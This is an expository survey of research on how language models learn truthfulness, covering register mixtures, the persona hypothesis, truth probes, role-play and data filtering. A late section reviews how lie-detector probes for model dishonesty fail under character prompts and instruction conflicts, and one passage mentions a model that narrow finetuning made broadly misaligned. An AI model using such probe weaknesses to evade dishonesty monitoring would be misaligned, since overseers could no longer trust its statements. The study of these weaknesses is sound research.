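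Familiar fiction had a smaller effect than unfamiliar invented statements. Statements from fiction led the median model to stop accepting 27% of the true statements about cities it had previously accepted, or 17% when the fictional statements were all correct within their stories. With the two sets of unfamiliar invented statements, the figures were 51% and 53%. For word meanings, they were 34% and 29% with fiction, and 49% and 67% with the invented statements.

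One would expect this if the models recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and set it aside, while Norminsk could be a real town they have not encountered. The study did not test recognition directly, though. It estimated familiarity from how the statements were made and from the probabilities that the models gave to the names. Another possible explanation is that the models inferred a register from the context and applied it too widely. They could answer "true", "false" or "neither true nor false", and either of the last two counted as giving up a truth. A model that had just read 100 statements about places that do not exist might reasonably guess that the next one would be of the same kind.

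Dies and colleagues ran a parallel test on the models' activations. They trained probes to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained them with the fictional or invented statements counted as true. The retrained probes reclassified few true statements as not true: under 2% for cities, under 4% for medicines and under 8% for word meanings. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so these small figures show only that a probe can group fictional statements with true ones without misclassifying many of the true ones. The test didn't measure how 100 preceding statements affect the activations, so it can't show whether the models' internal representation of truth stayed stable when their answers changed.

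## How predicting text can teach a model which texts are true

Next-word prediction rewards a model for recognising registers. Text in some registers is accurate more often than text in others, so the same training can also teach the model something about which texts are reliable.

### Inferring the register from the context

Suppose, for simplicity, that every document belongs to exactly one register r. The probability of the next word is then a sum over registers:

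P(next | context) = Σᵣ P(r | context) × P(next | r, context)

P(r | context) is the probability that the text so far comes from register r, and P(next | r, context) is the probability that a text in that register would continue with this word. By Bayes' rule, P(r | context) is proportional to the register's share of the training text multiplied by the probability of this context in that register.

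Take the question of whether Lake Orra freezes, and suppose that it does and that every text gives either the true answer or the same popular false one. All the numbers in this example are invented. Reference works make up 0.5 of the training text and give the true answer 0.9 of the time. Forums make up 0.4 and are right 0.4 of the time, and fiction makes up 0.1 and is right 0.2 of the time. If nothing in the context hints at the register, the chance of a true answer is

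0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.63.

Now suppose the context opens like an encyclopedia entry. The likelihood of such an opening is 0.8 for reference texts and 0.1 for both forum posts and fiction. Multiplying these likelihoods by the shares gives 0.40, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each product by their total, 0.45, gives the new weights in the second row of the table, and the chance of a true answer rises to 0.84. The table also shows a forum cue (likelihoods 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1) and a different mixture with more fiction.

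| Mixture and cue | Reference | Forum | Fiction | Chance of a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture, no cue | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| First mixture, encyclopedic cue | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| First mixture, forum cue | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| More fiction, no cue | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| More fiction, encyclopedic cue | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

Identifying the register improves prediction. In the first mixture, a model that always gives the true answer a probability of 0.63 has an average loss of 0.95 bits on this answer. If it could identify the register with certainty, its loss would average 0.70 bits.

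After a forum cue, the false answer becomes the likelier one, so training rewards the model for an imitative falsehood.

A clear cue also reduces the effect of changing the mixture. Without a cue, the extra fiction lowers the chance of a true answer by 9 percentage points, but with the encyclopedic cue the drop is less than 4. This protection depends on the cue being rare in other registers. If the fiction consisted of parodies, 80% of which opened like an encyclopedia, the cue would raise the chance in the second mixture only from 54% to 59%.

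The equation describes the statistics of the text, but not how a model computes them. A model could get the same probabilities from a huge number of separate associations between phrases and answers, without forming a general estimate of reliability. Only experiments can show whether a model forms such an estimate.

### The persona hypothesis

Register is only a rough guide to reliability, since a hydrologist and a crank can post in the same forum thread. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models also sort speakers. The paper calls any source of text, such as the BBC or an individual poster, an agent, with its own beliefs and style. A *persona* is a cluster of agents with shared features. For example, agents who are usually right may share a formal style or agree on certain facts, and so form a truthful persona. The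 mixture equation works the same way with personas in place of registers.

The same persona can write in different registers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that someone may write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same values. A careful hydrologist, for example, has the same persona in a journal article and in a forum post. A model that recognised the persona could therefore treat the post as more reliable than the average post on that forum.

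The hypothesis is that a model infers from the context whether the speaker belongs to a truthful group, represents this in its activations and continues the text accordingly. Under this hypothesis, the model can do so only if the truthful speakers in its training data have features in common.

To test for such an inference, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, and recorded its activations as it processed each question. An automatic judge marked Alpaca's answers as truthful or untruthful. They then trained a linear probe on half the questions to predict the mark from the question's activations alone. On the other half, the probe reached an F1 of about 65% at layer 17. It did better as Alpaca processed more of the question, and it performed at chance on the fixed instruction that preceded every question. It also beat guessing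 in five of the six largest question categories, so it was not just detecting topics on which Alpaca did badly.

Still, 65% is modest, because Alpaca answered only 39% of a held-out set of questions truthfully, so always predicting "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time. Joshi and colleagues report a probe accuracy of at most about 70%.

The probe may also have been reading the model's confidence rather than a persona. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a similar probe for each of six newer models, using trivia questions. The probe's direction was the difference between a model's average activations on questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. This direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not on mathematical word problems. A question's position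 along the direction correlated strongly with whether the model said "I don't know" without being invited to, so the probe seems to capture confidence. A mistake about who won a gymnastics medal in 1948 has little to do with truthful or untruthful personas, so probes of this type could work fairly well on a model that had no truthful persona.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers that saw only the wording of the questions, as encoded by a separate model. One of these slightly outperformed the probe on the trivia questions but did worse on the other factual datasets. Joshi and colleagues trained and tested their probe on random halves of one benchmark, and a probe that relied on surface wording would do best in that setting.

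### Finetuning on true and false answers

A finetuning experiment by Joshi and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They finetuned Alpaca on TruthfulQA questions with either the true or the false answers, then tested it on 164 other questions about unrelated facts. Learning that blood type does not determine personality should not help a model answer a question about weather and climate. As controls, they finetuned two more models on ordinary question-and-answer data from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

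| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate misconceptions test, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Finetuning on true answers raised the model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 39% to 74%, and finetuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Neither control improved, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise. Truthfulness also rose in categories that the researchers had left out of finetuning, and a quarter of the finetuning examples worked as well as all of them. That would have been too little data to teach the model new facts, which fits the idea that finetuning selected a persona the model already had.

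Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may have a simpler explanation, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge: the model could have learned to answer "no" more often. The misconceptions test, which comes from another benchmark, is a better check. On that test, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, with a margin of error of more than 10 on each figure, while training on false answers lowered it by over 23. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn a general habit of repeating popular falsehoods than that it can learn one of telling the truth.

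### An artificial world of truthful and untruthful speakers

To test whether truthful speakers must share features, the researchers created arithmetic training data that they could control. Each line names a speaker and gives an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator has two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose at random which one counts as true. They then trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on these equations.

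In one version of the world, speakers A and B use the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C and D use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each speaker is reliable about a different set of operators. The training data still contains every true answer, but no speaker is reliable in general. A probe was trained on half the operators to predict whether the model's next answer would be true, then tested on the rest. It did better in the version with a truthful group. In the other version, its scores varied widely from run to run.

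Joshi and colleagues also introduced new speakers whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and looked at what the model predicted for the fourth. When the training data included a truthful group, the model predicted correct answers for speakers who had been right about the other three operators and wrong answers for those who had been wrong. Without such a group, it predicted wrong answers for even the most truthful new speaker, because the familiar speaker who most resembled them was wrong about the fourth operator.

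Just before the model answered, probes on its activations recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever speaker the line named. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation never got above 48%. The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that suited the speaker. If larger models do the same, finetuning would need to change only which answer the model outputs, which would explain why so few examples were enough for Alpaca.

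The task is easier in this world than in real text because each line names its speaker. But the true answers are true only because the experimenters drew them at random. When A and B disagree with C and D, swapping the words "true" and "false" throughout would produce a world of the same kind. The model learned which speakers belonged to each of the two camps, but it had no way of learning which camp was right.

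### How a truth signal can form without stylistic cues

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to separate true from false statements without relying on style, the most obvious feature for truthful speakers to share. The only assumption is that true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false beside false. For example, someone who has just written that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

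Their artificial training examples have the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects (the capital of France, Churchill's nationality) and y and y′ are attributes (Paris, British). Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from the set A of all attributes. A model that overlooks this link can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|. A model that checks the first pair knows whether to trust its memory for the second. When there are many attributes, this knowledge saves

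H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example, which is 1 bit if half the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. This is the mixture equation with just two sources, one accurate and one random.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a transformer with a single layer uses the link:

1. The network learns to retrieve the correct attribute for each subject.
2. On reading a pair, it adds the retrieved attribute to its internal vector and subtracts the attribute that the text actually gave. It also does the reverse for the subject.
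3. If the pair is true, these contributions largely cancel and the vector is short. If the pair is false, they do not cancel and the vector is longer.
4. Layer normalisation, a standard step that scales all vectors to the same length, makes whatever is left in a short vector larger. The prediction for the second attribute is therefore confident after a true pair and hesitant after a false one.

They prove that in this model a linear probe can separate true from false pairs only after the normalisation step.

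A trained version with 512 subjects and 99% true examples learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model's predictions after false pairs became less certain. With no false examples, this version never developed the signal, although a simpler one with fixed attention did. Small transformers went through the same two phases when trained on simple English sentences, with true statements placed beside true ones and false beside false.

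In this experiment, a statement counts as "true" if it pairs a subject with the attribute that usually accompanies it in the training data. If a thousand texts said that Lake Orra never freezes and one correctly said that it does, the same mechanism would lead the model to classify the correct statement as false.

### Checks in ordinary text and pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues first looked for clusters of falsehoods in 2,913 news articles, using existing annotations that mark whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. Only 2.1% of the events certainly did not happen, but two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support for their assumption, because an accurate report that nobody drowned also mentions an event that did not happen. The result shows that denials cluster in news articles, but it is little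 evidence that false claims do.

The researchers had Llama-3-8B complete a sentence about which language somebody speaks. The correct ending was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences of the same sort than after two true ones. The researchers then calculated the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements and added it to the model's activations. This tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences, so the difference affects the model's output. One would expect the drop after false sentences if the model had inferred that the speaker was unreliable, but it could also have been continuing a pattern of wrong endings.

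To see when the signal arises, they examined versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, saved at different points in pretraining. In the table, recall is how often the model's top choice completed a factual statement correctly. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones. The probe classified these statements as true or false.

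| Training step | Recall | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

As in the small model, the entropy gap kept growing after recall levelled off, but the two phases overlapped and nothing emerged abruptly. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that layer normalisation produced the signal in Pythia. The mechanism in the small model is therefore one way a truth signal can arise, and large models probably use others.

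A model's answers do not necessarily improve as smoothly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether many checkpoints of OLMo3, another open model, could distinguish what is true from what sounds true. The prompt contained obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", all correctly labeled. The model then had to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Its performance rose and fell suddenly throughout pretraining, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. In a related arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model's score went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training.

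### From reliable speakers to truth

Learning which speakers tend to agree with each other does not explain why a model would favour the ones who are right. One suggestion is that true statements are easier to compress. Correct arithmetic follows a few rules, whereas each random error has to be memorised separately. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The text did not identify the source of either solution.

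Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of the correct solution and every possible wrong one. A model that just reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The more common method compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which exaggerates the effect. If twelve different errors split the other 50% evenly, each gets about 4%, so the correct solution is far more probable than any one of them.

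Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. (The usual method put the larger model at 87%.) When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 44% and 49% at every model size, and slightly closer to 50% among solutions of equal length. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct share reached 56%. Attempts to show that compression was the cause failed, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as the motivation for the study.

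Training on prediction alone therefore seems to favour truth slightly over scattered mistakes, but usually not over a consistent falsehood. This matters for register because many unreliable texts, such as astrology and well-made fiction, follow consistent rules. Real training data may still favour the truth in a way these experiments leave out, since reference works largely agree with each other while astrologers, flat-earthers and novelists each depart from them differently. Truthful texts might then form the largest cluster, but this would not help the model reject an error that the reference works share.

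A model may also learn to represent how familiar a statement's wording is instead of whether the statement is true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements that probes could separate almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.96) and altered them by adding typos, reversing the usual word order as Yoda does, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. In all the model families they tested, the probes did worse when the new wording was less probable under the model. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline was not just a failure of old probes to adapt. It persisted on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

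Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to wording seen in training. Poorer understanding of the garbled sentences could also explain the findings, since a system has to work out what a statement means before it can represent it as true. Either way, a probe developed on tidy encyclopedic sentences may perform much worse on forum posts, even when the posts make the same claims.

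Most probes also have to label every statement true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model needs a third category for statements where it has too little support for either the claim or its negation. "Lake Orra never freezes" should fall into this category if the model's training data never mentioned Lake Orra. The paper reports that common linear classifiers do not find reliable directions for truth.

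Results from Ying and colleagues, whose probes transferred well between facts about the world and facts within stories, can reconcile such failures with the successes. A single probe trained on every type of truth and lie in their study worked well on all of them, including answers changed to please a user, on which their other probes had failed. A general truth direction therefore exists alongside narrower ones. But steering a model along the general direction slightly reduced its confidence in correct answers, whereas steering along the narrow directions increased it. Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama along a direction derived from statements of a single type, so their success does not show that models use a general representation of truth when they answer.

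### Truth probes in role-play and fiction

A direction in the activations could represent either truth or what the current speaker would say. Only the second kind should change when the model plays a character who is wrong. Several studies from 2026 test this, with mixed results.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to distinguish right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, using the activations of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. After they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, the probes classified wrong answers as factual and right answers as not factual. The probes had apparently learned which answer was appropriate in the conversation, which had matched the true answer until the rules changed.

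The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to keep such instructions from affecting its outputs. They replayed one conversation in which a model claims to be conscious and another in which it talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's outputs changed little for basic science facts but flipped for questions about the conversation's subject. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the outputs switched back and forth depending on which model was speaking.

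Stories had a much smaller effect. After the model had written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of related facts hardly changed. This fits a finding by Dies and colleagues that models give up fewer true beliefs after reading familiar fiction than after reading unfamiliar invented statements. Clear signs of fiction may lead a model to keep a story's claims apart from its other knowledge. But the model had also stopped narrating by the time it was questioned about the story, whereas it was still in character in the role-played conversations, and this could explain the difference instead. The researchers tested only two stories, too few to tell these explanations apart.

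In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less movement. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and scored false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On their scale, false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Finetuning the model to play a character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character nearly all the time. It defended such claims in only 14% of cases when challenged. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12. The scores of harmful falsehoods rose by 0.28 in a model that narrow finetuning had made broadly misaligned.

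Role-play did affect the activations. The probes consistently gave higher scores to false claims the character would have believed than to equally false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that the probes may track how coherent or probable a statement is, and a claim about the aether is more probable in a conversation with a Victorian naturalist.

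The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations, and one of their topics was the model's own consciousness, about which the model may never have had a firm view. Sturgeon and colleagues used a description of the character and settled facts. The difference does not seem to come from where the statement appeared, since their results changed little when they scored statements as the model's own words instead of the user's.

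von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how much depends on the probe. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Then they tested whether probes could distinguish the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. In the first column of scores below, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by noticing which prompt describes a strange character. In the second, both answers follow the character's prompt.

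The last column comes from a separate test in which the right answer breaks an instruction. For example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe should rank "(13)" above "[11]". All scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the character's prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
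| Statements made under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The earlier probes, in the first four rows, all score well in the first column, but two fall below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the answer. In the last column, all four rank the wrong answer above the right one nearly every time, which suggests that they respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions. In ordinary training data, following instructions is easy to confuse with truth because a chat model's instructions normally call for true answers.

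The final row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included questions where the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, so following instructions and telling the truth required different answers, and its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its 0.98 under the characters' prompts is more informative, because its training data contained no such characters. It scored lower on characters from fictional worlds than on historical ones or present-day believers in false theories. Other confounding factors probably remain, since on one of the other models the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the separate tests of this kind but only 0.17 under the characters' prompts.

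The new probe's success shows that a model playing a flat-earther still carries information about the answer it would normally give. It is harder to tell whether that information concerns truth, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the normal assistant answered correctly. On those questions, a probe for truth would get the same score as a probe for the assistant's usual answer. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

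## What happens when the mixture of registers changes

A model learns which texts are reliable from its training data, so changing the mixture of registers could change its stance toward truth. Developers change the mixture whenever they filter web pages or add a collection of books. Researchers have studied in some detail how this affects general ability, but have seldom measured its effect on truthfulness.

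### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues compared 19 small models, each with 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. They gave each model different training text, selected mainly by CORE register label. They used a version of their web collection that had not gone through the usual cleaning rules, because those rules might remove more text from some registers than from others. A few registers had too little text, so the model trained on spoken language went through its data about three times.

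Every model then answered questions from nine multiple-choice benchmarks. Three consist of science exam questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), and MMLU covers 57 subjects from anatomy to US politics. The others test physical common sense (PIQA), social situations (SIQA), general common sense (CommonsenseQA), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). Random guessing would score about 31% on average.

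| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal parts hybrids, instructions, description of things and people, and opinion | 47.5 |
| The same with narrative added | 47.2 |
| The first mixture without opinion | 46.6 |
| FineWeb, a web collection that its developers filtered for quality | 46.6 |
| Hybrids of instructions and informational description | 46.5 |
| Unfiltered web text in its natural proportions | 45.7 |
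| Description of things and people | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational description | 43.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Spoken | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

No model trained on just one of the nine main registers did as well as one trained on the unfiltered web. Advertising did poorly, as most developers would expect. More surprisingly, a model trained on reviews, opinion blogs and sermons beat one trained on news articles by almost three points. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and description raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.5%.

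Training on documents that the classifier labelled as both instructions and informational description gave better results than training on either register alone. The researchers suggest that these hybrids have qualities that neither register has by itself. The hybrids might also just be fuller documents, since a page needs some length to both describe a thing and explain how to use it.

Adding forums and spoken text to the best mixtures lowered the average to about 46.4%. This doesn't prove that forum text is harmful, because every new register reduces the share of the others. Myntti and colleagues also trained only one model on each mixture, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the eight-point gap between the best mixture and informational persuasion.

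The models' rankings varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The model trained on instructions was among the best at physical common sense and sentence completion, but among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The informational description model led on MMLU and both ARC tests and was mediocre or poor on most of the rest. The narrative model did well on social situations and pronouns but barely beat guessing on ARC Challenge. The news model had a lower average than the model for its parent register, narrative, but did better on MMLU and ARC Challenge. Myntti and colleagues attribute this to the subjects that newspapers cover, such as politics, business and science. If they are right, some of the apparent effect of register is due to topic.

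### Why these scores say little about truthfulness

None of the nine benchmarks measures truthfulness. The science and MMLU questions measure accuracy, which a truthful model needs because it can't state facts it hasn't learned. But these questions aren't designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and the model picks an answer from a list instead of writing its own. The models were also weak, averaging just under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

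The model trained on informational persuasion may have scored low because advertisements contain little school science, so its score does not show that it had come to believe them. The score for opinion could instead hide a fault. Reviews and blogs might teach a model a good deal of common sense while also teaching it to state contested views as facts, and these benchmarks would measure only the common sense. The experiment shows that register affects what a small model can do. Finding out how register affects default assertion, absorption or internal truth representation would require other tests on the same models.

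### Adding fiction, nonfiction and newspapers

An experiment at the National Library of Norway and two universities included a truthfulness test. De la Rosa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion words, mostly Norwegian and other Scandinavian text, without the books and newspapers that publishers control. They then trained copies of this base model for 10,000 more steps, using a different part of the publishers' material for each copy.

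The evaluation covers 28 tasks in nine groups. The "Fairness & Truthfulness" group combines a test of social bias with NorTruthfulQA, a Norwegian test built around common misconceptions. The paper gives only a combined score for the two. Higher scores are better in every column below, and the last column is the total for all nine groups.

| Further training | Fairness & Truthfulness | World Knowledge | Total |
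|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 41.1 | 414.0 |
| Fiction | 48.0 | 39.7 | 408.2 |
| Nonfiction | 56.5 | 41.1 | 427.4 |
| Newspapers | 48.0 | 41.6 | 440.4 |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 53.9 | 41.9 | 441.0 |
| Books written in Norwegian | 55.4 | 41.6 | 427.9 |
| Translated books | 48.2 | 41.0 | 409.5 |

Fiction appears to make a model less truthful and nonfiction more truthful, with a gap of 8.5 points between them on the combined score. Nonfiction left World Knowledge unchanged, so its higher score probably doesn't come from added factual knowledge. Nonfiction may have made the model's answers more careful, but these results don't establish that.

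But newspapers lowered the combined score exactly as much as fiction did, and they consist largely of sincere assertion, so the drop was not simply due to a larger share of invented text. The bias test could explain all of these differences, since novels and news reports both describe people in ways that might reinforce stereotypes. The fiction collection is also less than half the size of the nonfiction one, so the model went over the fiction more than twice as often in the same number of steps.

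The scoring adds further uncertainty. For each task, the researchers kept the best result over several prompts and several numbers of worked examples, which tends to favor lucky results. A model they trained from scratch on all the material scored lower than the base model on the combined measure (51.0 against 53.5) but came out ahead when they aggregated by rank. The NorTruthfulQA results on their own would be better evidence than the combined score.

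Newspapers raised the total score far more in the Norwegian experiment than one would expect from the English one. Most of that gain came from Norwegian grammar and usage, where the score rose by 52%, and from translation, where it rose by 27%. Edited newspaper prose is good training data for both skills, and the English benchmarks did not test either. The Norwegian researchers also added newspapers to a model already trained on a broad mixture, whereas Myntti and colleagues trained their news model only on news. Fiction lowered the total score by 1.4%, but it gave the best score for varied and readable writing.

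### How quality filters change the mixture

Few developers set quotas for registers. More often they run a *quality filter*, a program that scores each web page and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues used their WebOrganizer labels to measure how two common filters change the proportions of topics and formats. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page. The other, DCLM-fasttext, selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

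The table gives each format's percentage share of the collection before and after filtering. The last column gives a mixture that Wettig and colleagues optimised for MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Format | Original | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
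| News Article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Product Page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |

Filtering with DCLM-fasttext nearly triples the share of stories, poems and lyrics and cuts news by more than half, though the developer probably intends neither. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of encyclopedic articles and reduces creative writing. Both filters remove most product pages. They also change the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu, for example, raises science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%.

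Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's benefit came from these shifts. They matched the filter's proportions of each combination of topic and format, but picked the pages within each combination at random. They then trained models with about a billion parameters on these pages. Matching the proportions gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on nine benchmarks, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. FineWeb-Edu therefore works mostly by favouring certain kinds of page, at least at this small scale.

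The researchers trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from the proportions. They used it to search for the optimised mixture, allowing no category to grow more than 6.5-fold. The larger models scored 51.6% on average when trained on the original collection. The average rose to 53.4% with optimised formats, 53.7% with optimised topics and 54.6% with both. Combining the optimised mixture with the FineWeb-Edu filter gave 56.2%, two points higher than the filter alone.

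The best mixture depended heavily on the target benchmark. For MMLU, the search raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8%. For HellaSwag, it cut academic writing and raised tutorials to 20.2%. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "data quality" depends on the task a developer has in mind. They used the same nine benchmarks as Myntti and colleagues, so they did not measure truthfulness either.

A developer could run the same search with a truthfulness benchmark as the target, but the tiny models' scores could be misleading. In the original TruthfulQA results, larger models repeated more misconceptions because they had learned them better. A mixture that scores well with 50 million parameters may do so only because models that small have not yet learned the misconceptions.

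### Would removing unreliable registers help?

The argument for removal is that a model can't learn falsehoods it never reads. If novels and advertisements contain more false statements about the world than reference works do, leaving them out should make the model's default assertions more truthful. In the invented mixture used earlier for Lake Orra, removing all the fiction raises the chance of a true answer from 63% to 68% when the context gives no hint of the register. After an encyclopedic opening, the chance rises only from 84% to 85%, because the opening already leads the model to give the fiction less weight.

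Removing a register also removes true statements, some of which may not appear elsewhere. For example, a hotel's website may be the only page that gives Lake Orra's water temperature in March. Many falsehoods would remain, since misconceptions also circulate in opinion pieces, news reports and textbooks. Removing a register is a reasonable way to remove falsehoods only if they are concentrated there and its true statements are available elsewhere.

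Training a model only on an encyclopedia is an extreme test of the idea. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained one copy of BERT on two billion words of Wikipedia and another on the same amount of text, a quarter of it from novels. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and the researchers had each copy write sentences by repeatedly blanking out and replacing words. One sentence from the Wikipedia-only copy gave two dates in 1902 for elections to the "lok sabha" in British India, but the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, dates only from 1952.

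This false sentence reads exactly like a sincere assertion, though the model that produced it was trained without novels or advertisements. The model had learned the style of encyclopedia articles about elections without learning which elections took place. The example shows that removing the other registers is not enough to prevent fabrication. It cannot show how often fabrication happens, because BERT is an old, small model and Roland and So did not check its sentences for truth.

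On unseen Wikipedia articles, the copy of BERT whose training data included novels filled in 63% of the missing words correctly, against 65% for the copy trained without them. It was worse at some proper names but better at pronouns, at *could* and *would*, and at *know* and *want*. Novelists write a lot about what characters know, want and wrongly believe. A model trained without such text might be worse at keeping a speaker's beliefs apart from the facts, although nobody has tested this on these two copies.

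### Further training on Wikipedia

Developers can add good text at the end of training instead of removing bad text. An early experiment with this approach had a disappointing result. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), Lee, Ping and colleagues continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia alone. They gave it opening sentences and compared its continuations with the relevant Wikipedia articles. Their main measure was *named-entity error*, the share of names, dates and similar items in the continuations that did not appear in the article. They also counted how many continuations followed from sentences in the article, according to an automatic checker.

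| Training | Named-entity error (%) | Supported by Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.4 | 2.9 |
| Further training on Wikipedia | 52.5 | 2.8 |
| The same, with the article's title before each sentence | 34.4 | 4.2 |
| The same, learning only from the second half of each sentence | 31.6 | 7.6 |

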